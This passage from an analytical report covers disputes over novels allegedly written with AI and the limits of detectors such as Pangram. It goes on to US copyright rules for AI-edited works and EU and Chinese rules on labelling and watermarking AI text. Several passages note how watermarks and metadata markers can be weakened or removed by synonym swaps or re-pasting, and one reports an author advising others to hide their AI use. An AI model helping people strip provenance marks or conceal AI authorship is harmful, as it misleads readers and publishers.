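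Detector results seem to have played no direct part in the agency's decision. Falade suspected that someone had put his book through faulty detection software, which Gerald denied. According to SmarterArticles, some trade publications ran the manuscript through Pangram, and a journalist reported 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions in it. Such counts are nearly useless without the length of the text. If they cover a novel of 80,000 words, there is about one em dash per 1,700 words, a rate many human novelists exceed.

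Plagiarism Today's best argument against Falade is that his agents gave up a commission of probably $300,000 or more, which they would hardly do without serious doubts. That is good evidence that they had stopped trusting him. But an agency sells to the same editors year after year, so it might also drop a client it thought was probably innocent. The agents made the decision themselves, without any published standard of proof, and who wrote the prose is still unresolved.

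### Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*

Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), came out with Éditions du Boréal in Quebec and Grasset in France. Nwafor (2026), in *I didn't use AI to write my novel*, reports that the novel won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a major French prize. On 2 September, the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, included it in its first selection of 16 novels.

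A pseudonymous account on X then posted Pangram results rating Thélyson Orélien's novel 100% AI-generated, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software and publishes short summaries of publishing news, so its account of the details is weaker evidence than the parties' own statements. On 25 September the Goncourt academy removed the novel from its list. The prize is worth about 10 euros but can add hundreds of thousands of sales, according to Murua's *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (2026).

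Orélien denied the accusation and said he was putting together a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the book, as Agence France-Presse reported in The Citizen's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026). The academy therefore acted before he had presented his evidence. He also said he had drafted the novel in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. A draft shown to date from 2019 would be strong evidence that he wrote the passages it shares with the printed book, but it would not cover passages he added or rewrote later.

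In October Grasset sent the press a letter in which Orélien again denied using AI but admitted to past plagiarism (The News International, *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing*, 2026). Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) identifies the plagiarised works as a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. The admission hurts his credibility, but it isn't evidence about whether he used AI. Boréal said on 14 October that it would keep selling the novel. Within days it confirmed that Orélien had stopped compiling proof that he wrote the book without AI. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026) gives no reason for his decision.

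Boréal then ended its relationship with the author because, it said, an external analysis had found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files (Entangled Text, *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author*, 2026). The publisher added that it could not establish exactly how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer.

Metadata is information that software stores in a file alongside the text, such as the program that created the file and the dates it was saved. An AI-related marker could get there if a writer exported a chapter from a chatbot, or perhaps opened his own chapter in a program with AI features. Unlike a watermark, such a marker can survive any amount of rewording, because it isn't in the words. It disappears if someone pastes the text into a new file. It also can't show how many of the words came from AI, so Boréal's caution was justified.

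The publishing commentator Jane Friedman writes in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) that Boréal found its evidence of AI use in early versions of the manuscript, so Orélien might have been better off without those files.

In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled an edition of Orélien's novel planned for spring 2027. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Rowohlt cited undisclosed use of generative AI, which in its view undermines authorship. Unlike the 100% figure on X, this reason doesn't depend on how much of the novel AI wrote. Any concealed use would be enough, but that still requires showing that Orélien used AI, which he denies.

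### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's *Wild Horse Country*

The dispute over *Wild Horse Country* is the best documented of the three because the agent's letter to her colleagues became public. Kathleen Schmidt reposted the letter on Substack from the journalist Jeff Sneider's newsletter.

The agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates in Britain, had checked for AI use before selling the book. When she took on the author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, she asked whether Mertens had used AI, and Mertens said no. The agency's contract bars clients from using AI in their work except for background research. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through two detectors, Grammarly's and Winston AI's, and both rated them human-written.

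One morning in November a British publisher told O'Keefe that Pangram's paid version indicated AI generation in the text. Friedman, citing other reports, identifies the publisher as Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House. Mertens said that she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools but no language model for her prose. She gave O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe consulted the agency's two managing directors and dropped Mertens the same day "out of an abundance of caution". O'Keefe also suspended every pending deal and began to unwind those already agreed. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the agreed deals included a two-book deal with Ullstein in Germany, and that Mertens is taking legal advice. In her public statement, in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations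 she used AI to write book* (2026), Mertens says that drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the book herself.

O'Keefe wrote that there was now a significant question mark over the novel and that she couldn't represent work that was "AI generated or enhanced". She did not write that Mertens had broken the contract, but in practice an unresolved doubt about whether Mertens had was enough to end the relationship.

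It's hard to judge how strong that doubt should have been. Pangram has very rarely flagged human writing as AI in independent tests, but a 90,000-word novel contains 180 passages of 500 words. If a detector wrongly flagged one human passage in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 16% of wholly human novels would contain at least one flagged passage. Chance would be a far less likely explanation if a large part of a book were flagged, though an author's style might repeatedly trigger the same error. O'Keefe called the result "very concerning" but gave no percentage.

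The two earlier results don't refute Pangram's. O'Keefe tested only portions, perhaps not the ones that Pangram flagged, and a "human" verdict is weak evidence when the detector often misses AI text. Grammar tools are a possible explanation but not an obvious one, because scores from EditLens, a detector that Pangram staff helped to build, barely changed after Grammarly's corrections.

### How agents and publishers use detectors

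Friedman writes that agents and publishers who check manuscripts mostly use Pangram, and that Penguin Random House has openly said it uses AI detection. The Wall Street Journal reported in August, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that some agents run detectors on manuscripts, some don't ask about AI and hope it never comes up, and others refuse any author who uses it, even for research. The agent Emma Dries said that agents and editors "are now being asked to essentially be police".

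Publishers often have little in their contracts to enforce. An executive at one of the five largest publishers told the newspaper that the company had decided against adding specific language on AI because the technology was changing so fast. Penguin Random House requires "original" work, but a writer who had a chatbot tighten her dialogue might sincerely believe the result was original. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that Penguin Random House has trained editorial staff to agree on limits for AI use with authors and illustrators.

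A detector result doesn't always lead a publisher to drop a book. Tuhin Chakrabarty, whose LAMP collection records how professional writers edit AI paragraphs, ran the bestselling romance *Daggermouth* through Pangram for a research paper. The Atlantic cited the paper in an article arguing that the book had hallmarks of AI use. The author, H.M. Wolfe, denied it. Her publisher, Simon & Schuster, stood by her and said that nobody should judge an author's work using tools that have produced false positives. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, replied that several independent studies had confirmed its accuracy. Both statements can be true, because an accurate detector can still produce some false positives.

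Chakrabarty suggested that money played a part, because the book was already a success. *Wild Horse Country* was still on submission when its agent dropped it, so a publisher had less money at stake. This financial difference doesn't show which decision was right.

Friedman describes a more careful use of Pangram. If it rates the first seven paragraphs of a chapter as human and the next 18 as AI, for example, an editor could tell the writer that AI seems to have played some part in the book and ask how. An answer about particular passages is easier to check than a general denial. But the writer may hear the question as an accusation the editor already believes. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers who say editors falsely accused them are left wondering what triggered the result.

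### What writing records can show

All three authors either said they had evidence of how they worked or promised to produce it. These kinds of records differ a lot in what they can establish.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separately saved drafts | How the text changed from one draft to the next | What the author did between drafts, and whether the dates are genuine |
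| Automatic version history | When each passage first appeared, and how quickly | Whether the author composed the passage or brought it in |
| Log of typing and pasting | Every insertion, deletion and paste, with its time | Where the typed or pasted words came from |
| Notes and messages | That the author had the plot or characters by a certain date | Who worded the sentences |
| File metadata | Which programs saved the file, and when | How much of the text a program wrote |

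Software that logs typing and pasting gives the most detail about how a passage was written. If 1,800 words of a chapter appear in a single second, the log records one large paste, whereas a passage composed on the spot would build up over hours, with pauses and deletions. But novelists also paste when they move chapters between files, or when an editor returns a corrected manuscript. The log becomes useful when the author can show an earlier version of the same passage somewhere else. A record of typing doesn't prove authorship either, because a writer can retype text she didn't compose.

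Such a log also has to run from the start of drafting, so an author can't create one now for a novel drafted in 2019. A writer who moves between a notebook, a phone and two computers will have gaps in the log. Many authors won't want to keep a record of every sentence they deleted, let alone give it to an agent.

A publisher could learn much more from an author's ordinary drafts by finding the first one that contains each passage the detector flagged. If the passage already appears in a file that reliably dates from before chatbots, the detector was almost certainly wrong about it. If it appears complete in the ninth draft, with no trace in the eighth, the author has something specific to explain. If it grew gradually over several drafts, AI may still have helped, but a chatbot is much less likely to have written it in one go.

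Eleven drafts of a 90,000-word novel can total nearly a million words, too many for anyone to read in a day. Software can compare the drafts quickly, but O'Keefe does not mention such a comparison in the letter.

### Friedman's case against drafts

Friedman argues that drafts and notes prove little, however many an author has. Eleven drafts show that the author didn't get a finished novel from a single prompt, which is how many people, she writes, imagine AI is used. But writers also give a chatbot their notes and a manuscript they are stuck on, then ask it over many conversations to repair a plot hole, improve the ending or fix the pacing. Having drafts and notes makes the AI more useful for this, so a writer who revised with AI would have much the same files as one who didn't.

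Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose that half of novelists who work without AI could produce eleven drafts and a notebook, as could half of those who revise with AI, but only one in 50 of those who have a chatbot generate the whole book. Producing the drafts and notebook would then raise the odds that a novelist wrote the book unaided, rather than generated all of it, by a factor of 25. It would not change the odds that the novelist wrote it unaided rather than revised it with AI.

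So Friedman is right that the mere existence of drafts proves little. But her conclusion that drafts prove "little to nothing" goes too far, because their contents can distinguish unaided from AI-assisted revision, at least in some passages. In her own account of the Orélien case, early versions of his manuscript apparently gave Boréal the evidence it had lacked. Drafts can therefore also be evidence in an author's favour.

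Friedman also advises writers against making a special effort to create a paper trail. Plagiarism Today instead recommends that authors write in software that keeps a history, save their notes and disclose any AI use, though it admits that this may not convince anyone. Plagiarism Today's advice seems better for an author whose work a detector may one day flag, because keeping a version history takes almost no effort and can't be done afterwards. Friedman may still be right about how agents behave, since Mertens lost the contract despite having eleven drafts.

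#### Replies from writers and their organisations

Friedman reports that many writers were outraged that a detector score counted for more than Mertens's drafts and notes, and that some agents were angry with O'Keefe for not defending her client. Their complaint is partly about the burden of proof, because Mertens couldn't inspect the reasoning behind the score and her accusers could reject her evidence without explaining what would have been enough.

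The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "human authored" certification on their books after they sign an attestation. The signed statement gives a publisher something to hold an author to, but it doesn't help anyone check whether it is true. Friedman told KERA that honour systems are broken and expects publishers to combine technical tools, human judgment and closer relationships with authors. Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, said agents were devising guidance as they went along.

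In 2025, 70 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Jonathan Franzen, asked publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines. To keep that pledge, a publisher needs a way to check manuscripts, and any method will sometimes cast doubt on an innocent author.

Checking would be less necessary if writers honestly disclosed their AI use, but disclosure can lead to rejection. Dries turned down a nonfiction writer whose work excited her after the writer admitted to often using AI for inspiration but said they had not used it for the prose. Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose their AI use, according to Entangled Text's article on Rowohlt.

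No court is known to have ruled on any of these decisions. Friedman explains that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that authors would face a bruising discovery process, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. For an accused author, those might include chatbot conversations. Discovery could help an author who worked without AI, because the provider's records would be better evidence than a detector score or a folder of drafts.

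### Four questions behind one accusation

Both sides in these disputes argue about whether an author "used AI", but the phrase covers several questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Falade | Orélien | Mertens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the author use AI? | He says only for research | He denies it; Boréal reported AI-related markers in files | She says only Grammarly's correction tools; Pangram indicated AI text |
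| How much of the text did AI write? | Not established | Boréal could not establish how he used AI | Not established |
| At what stage? | Not established | Friedman reports signs in early versions | Not established |
| Which promise is at issue? | An assurance to his agents that he used no AI in writing or editing | Rowohlt objects to undisclosed use | A contract clause that allows AI only for background research |

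A detector can help answer the first two questions but is poor evidence on the third, because wording alone doesn't reveal who wrote the first draft. Metadata can help show that someone used an AI program, and drafts are the best guide to the stage at which they used it.

Whether an author broke a promise depends on the promise's wording as well as on what the author did. If Falade's account of his research is true, he would have met the clause in Mertens's contract and probably the assurance his agents describe, but an agent who refuses all AI use would still turn him down. Read literally, O'Keefe's contract could forbid Mertens's grammar tools if they run on AI, although O'Keefe didn't make that argument. Markus Brinsa, who uses AI in his own writing, argues in *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI* that what matters is what the author promised and whether the evidence supports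 the accusation. By that standard, even a correct Pangram result would not be enough without the contract's wording.

The amount of AI text in a book matters to publishers even without a promise about it, because it can affect how much of the book copyright protects.

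## Copyright and labelling rules that turn on human editing

A publisher pays for the right to stop others from copying a book, but in the United States it may not get that right for passages that AI wrote. A manuscript can therefore be worth more if a person has substantially rewritten those passages. In the European Union, whether readers see a label on an AI-written article can depend on whether an editor checked its facts. American copyright depends instead on creative changes, so an edit that matters under one rule may not matter under the other.

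### What the US Copyright Office protects

The Copyright Office is the federal agency that registers works. Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing anyone for copying it.

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its position on AI output in a report of 29 January 2025. Copyright can protect such output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* explains that, under the report's conclusions, people keep the rights in their own work if it is still perceptible in the output. They can also own a creative arrangement of AI material, or creative changes they made to it.

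Who wrote the first draft therefore matters, and detectors are bad at determining this. If a student writes an essay and a chatbot polishes it, her own writing is still there and she owns it. *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, stresses that authors do not lose protection by using AI merely as an assisting tool. If the chatbot writes the essay and the student polishes it, she owns at most her changes.

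Prompts alone don't give a person copyright in the output. The US Copyright Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat in a robe that an AI system had made from a prompt. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression. The system filled these in and added an incongruous human hand. The Office concluded that a person who only writes prompts doesn't control the result, even after revising the prompt many times. It limited this conclusion to current, generally available technology, so it could take a different view of systems that follow instructions more exactly.

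The US Copyright Office's registration guidance of March 2023 requires applicants to disclose AI-made material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, describe the human contribution, and exclude the AI material from their claim. A registration can become invalid if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it. An author who hides AI use to keep a book deal may therefore weaken the copyright the publisher is buying.

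The Office applied this approach to a whole book in 2024, when it registered *AI Machinations*, a novel that Elisa Shupe had written with extensive use of ChatGPT. It had first refused. The registration covers her selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated text, so reprinting the novel would infringe her copyright, but copying a few of its AI-written sentences probably wouldn't.

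Light editing is unlikely to give the editor much copyright. Copyright doesn't cover single words or short phrases, so changing "weekly events" to "weekly talks" gives the editor no rights in the library sentence. She could make a similar change in every sentence, reach an edit share of 15%, and still own little or nothing. If she instead wrote two new paragraphs and reordered the rest, she would own the new paragraphs and perhaps the arrangement, even with the same edit share. The Office has set no percentage, because the test is whether the human contribution is creative.

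### Ten minutes of editing: *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

The best-known registration of an edited AI work is for an image by Kent Keirsey, who runs Invoke, a company that makes AI image software. He started with an AI-generated picture and altered it by inpainting, in which the user marks a region and has the AI fill it again. He decided where to inpaint and chose among several versions of each patch. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, notes that the final picture looks much like the original and that the alterations took about ten minutes.

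The Office refused the application in August 2024. Invoke then submitted a video of the whole process, and the Office registered the work on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report. Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling* credits the video with the reversal. The video showed which parts Keirsey had chosen and how many alternatives he had rejected, which the finished picture couldn't show.

Invoke claimed rights only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, not in the pieces themselves. Such a work is legally a compilation. The usual example is an anthology, whose editor can own the choice and order of the poems without owning any of them. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), a comment in a Harvard law journal, points out that the registration also advertised Invoke's software. That doesn't make the registration less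 valid, but it gave the company a reason to prepare its evidence unusually well.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) objects that inpainting also works through prompts. It argues that the Office should treat a prompt for one region the same as a prompt for the whole picture, and ask only whether the person made a minimally creative selection, by whatever means. The objection has some force, since the AI also drew every patch in Keirsey's picture. But Keirsey combined many patches into one image, whereas someone who picks the best of a hundred complete pictures arranges nothing.

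Keirsey gained by showing which parts the AI had made, whereas a novelist can lose an agent by disclosing AI use. The same version history could serve both, because a file that shows a passage came from a chatbot also shows how the writer changed it afterwards.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts and then edited the image with other software. The Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and in 2023 the Office refused the registration. Keirsey later obtained a registration after ten minutes of inpainting. The outcomes differed mainly because Allen claimed the whole picture and Keirsey claimed only his arrangement.

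Allen sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, in federal court in Colorado. On 25 August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him. The Office asked the court to rule in its favour instead, and Allen replied on 16 January 2026. Law360's filings tracker, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

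Allen and the Copyright Office disagree about what a prompt does. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera because a photographer also lets a machine produce the picture, and photographs have copyright. The Office replies that Midjourney created the expression Allen is claiming. Unlike a photographer, who sees the scene before pressing the button, a prompter learns details such as a cat's breed only from the finished image. But a street photographer doesn't choose the faces or poses of passersby, so lack of control over details can't fully explain why prompted images should be treated differently.

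In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author. It didn't have to decide how much human input is enough, because the applicant had named his machine as the only author. If Allen wins on the strength of his prompts, a writer might own the copyright in a chatbot's text without editing it. If he loses, rewriting the text will remain a much safer way to get protection than prompting the chatbot again.

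### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes providers responsible for marking AI output and deployers responsible for labelling it visibly. Deployers are the organisations and people that use an AI system professionally, such as newspapers.

Both duties now apply in full. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems until 2 December to comply. It was published on 24 July, about a week before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Newer systems got no extension (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026), and neither did deployers. An article that a chatbot wrote in June 2026 therefore needs a label if a newspaper published it in September, unless an exception applies. Fines for breaching either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide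 annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

Providers don't have to mark standard editing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe this as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Correcting grammar and spelling qualifies, as does minor stylistic polishing. Summaries don't, and neither does a rewrite that changes the style, structure and meaning of a text. (The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.)

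This exception covers AI that edits a person's text. It does not cover a person who edits an AI's text, because the system should have marked its output before she saw it. The number of words changed does not decide whether the exception applies. If a chatbot changes "a popular meeting place" to "an important meeting place", that is probably minor polishing. If it also changes "weekly talks" to "weekly events", it has changed what the library offers, and the guidelines place changes of meaning outside standard editing. A provider would have to make that judgment for each response, which helps explain why Anthropic watermarks everything.

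The European Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no mark, although the model chooses every word. It also gives a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of a text that needs no visible label because of the review. This implies that an unreviewed AI translation of a news article needs a label, even though the AI provider didn't have to mark it.

### How well marks must survive editing

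Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice promise marks that withstand word replacement, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase, translation into another language and back, changes of file format, and printing followed by scanning. They also have to test how well their marks resist deliberate removal and forgery.

Few text watermarks would meet the promise if it were taken literally. For example, OpenAI's detector misses most 400-token texts after a quarter of the words are replaced with synonyms. But the European Commission sets no minimum detection rate in the code. The promise applies only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, and companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. OpenAI could argue that nobody knows how to do much better without degrading the text. If a chatbot's provider also built the model, the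 Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether that is true.

The code requires both a signed record, such as Content Credentials, and a watermark for text in a PDF, Word or HTML file. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only the watermark. A log is optional and isn't sufficient on its own. AI detectors, which the code calls forensic detection, are also optional, because the drafters judged them too immature to meet the Act's requirements. So once somebody has edited a chatbot's answer, the legal scheme depends almost entirely on the watermark. The code acknowledges that watermarks are less reliable for free-form text, and lets providers limit access to the watermark detector to verified experts for now.

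### When a publisher can leave out the label

The labelling duty applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but the Commission interprets this broadly to include politics, health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development open to public debate. The duty covers an AI summary of a newspaper report on a town council's decision, and a company's AI-written investor report. It doesn't cover private correspondence or fantasy novels, so none of the three withdrawn novels would have needed a label, whatever their authors had done.

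The exception for reviewed text applies only if somebody who knows the subject checks the facts and somebody holds editorial responsibility. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the exception no longer applies if AI makes any material change to the text after the editor has signed off.

In every row of this table, a news site has a chatbot write a 600-word article about a council's budget vote, and its publisher holds editorial responsibility for the article.

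| What happens before publication | Label needed? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks the figures and claims, approves the article and changes six words | No |
| An editor makes the same checks and changes nothing | No |
| An editor corrects six spelling or grammar mistakes and checks nothing else | Yes |
| An editor rewrites half of the sentences for style without checking any facts | Yes |
| An editor checks and approves the article, then has the chatbot rewrite its opening | Yes, unless somebody reviews it again |

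The share of the text that was edited doesn't determine the outcome in any row. A careful editor may need to change very little if the draft is accurate, while a careless one can rewrite 300 words and still leave a wrong figure. Readers can't tell how careful the editor was, because the two versions with six changed words might look equally polished.

Six words are 1% of the article, so changing them in scattered places would leave about 95% of a watermark with a four-token seed. A fact-checker with access to the provider's detector could find that watermark in an article that lawfully has no label. Under US copyright law, changing six words would give the publisher almost nothing to own, however carefully the editor had checked the facts. The stylistic rewrite could earn copyright protection but would still need a label in the EU.

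#### Proof of review

Article 50 would be easier to enforce if publishers had to document each review, but the code explicitly does not require this. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must publish contact details and have a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures behind the review. The code also protects editorial independence and journalists' sources.

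A publisher could therefore meet the code's paperwork requirements while its only editor approves 40 AI articles in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. That is probably too little time to check a budget story, but an authority couldn't prove inadequate checking from the published articles alone and would need messages, version histories or a witness.

#### For and against the exception

A word threshold would be worse than the existing rule. If editors had to change, say, a fifth of an article to avoid the label, they could swap synonyms until they reached that share, which would leave the errors in place and make the watermark much weaker. The existing rule rewards checking, which helps readers. If the site had to label the article whether or not anyone checked it, the law would give it no reason to pay for that work. The rule also gives readers a named person or company to complain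 to when the article is wrong.

The case against the exception is that it doesn't fit the label's purpose. According to the code, a label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But a publisher qualifies for the exception by checking accuracy, which has no bearing on where the text came from. Once someone has checked the budget story, readers don't get a label telling them whether a person wrote it. The provider's watermark doesn't solve this, because ordinary readers may not have access to the detector.

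That objection is sound, but it concerns a choice that the legislators made openly. The lack of proof is more damaging, because it undermines the exception even if one accepts its aim of rewarding real review. The code allows signatories to record the nature of a review and the AI's part in the text. An easy partial remedy would be a one-line note of which facts the editor checked, which would distinguish the case in the first row of the table from the one in the third.

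The Commission offers publishers one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for content that AI has partly modified. Neither describes a chatbot's draft in which a person has changed a fifth of the words. The code lets publishers label only the AI-written part of a text, which works when AI wrote whole paragraphs but not when a person's corrections are scattered through the article.

### China's ban on removing labels

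China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of AI text, and a hidden label in file metadata. People who publish AI content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

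The Measures contain no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so the budget story would need a declaration even after a thorough check. They also don't specify how much a person must edit AI text before it stops counting as AI-generated. A journalist who rewrote the whole draft might reasonably believe that the duty to declare no longer applied, and an official might disagree.

The EU has no comparable ban on individuals. Companies that sign the code promise that their terms of use will forbid users to tamper with metadata marks, and that they won't offer tools meant to circumvent marks. The tampering clause doesn't mention watermarks, so an editor who rewrites a watermarked paragraph breaks neither that clause nor Article 50. In China, the word "maliciously" should protect her if ordinary editing removes a label, but she would still have to declare the AI content when she published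 it.

The Chinese rules also let a user ask for text without a visible label. The provider must first make the user responsible for labelling it and keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The EU code limits optional logs to the output itself.
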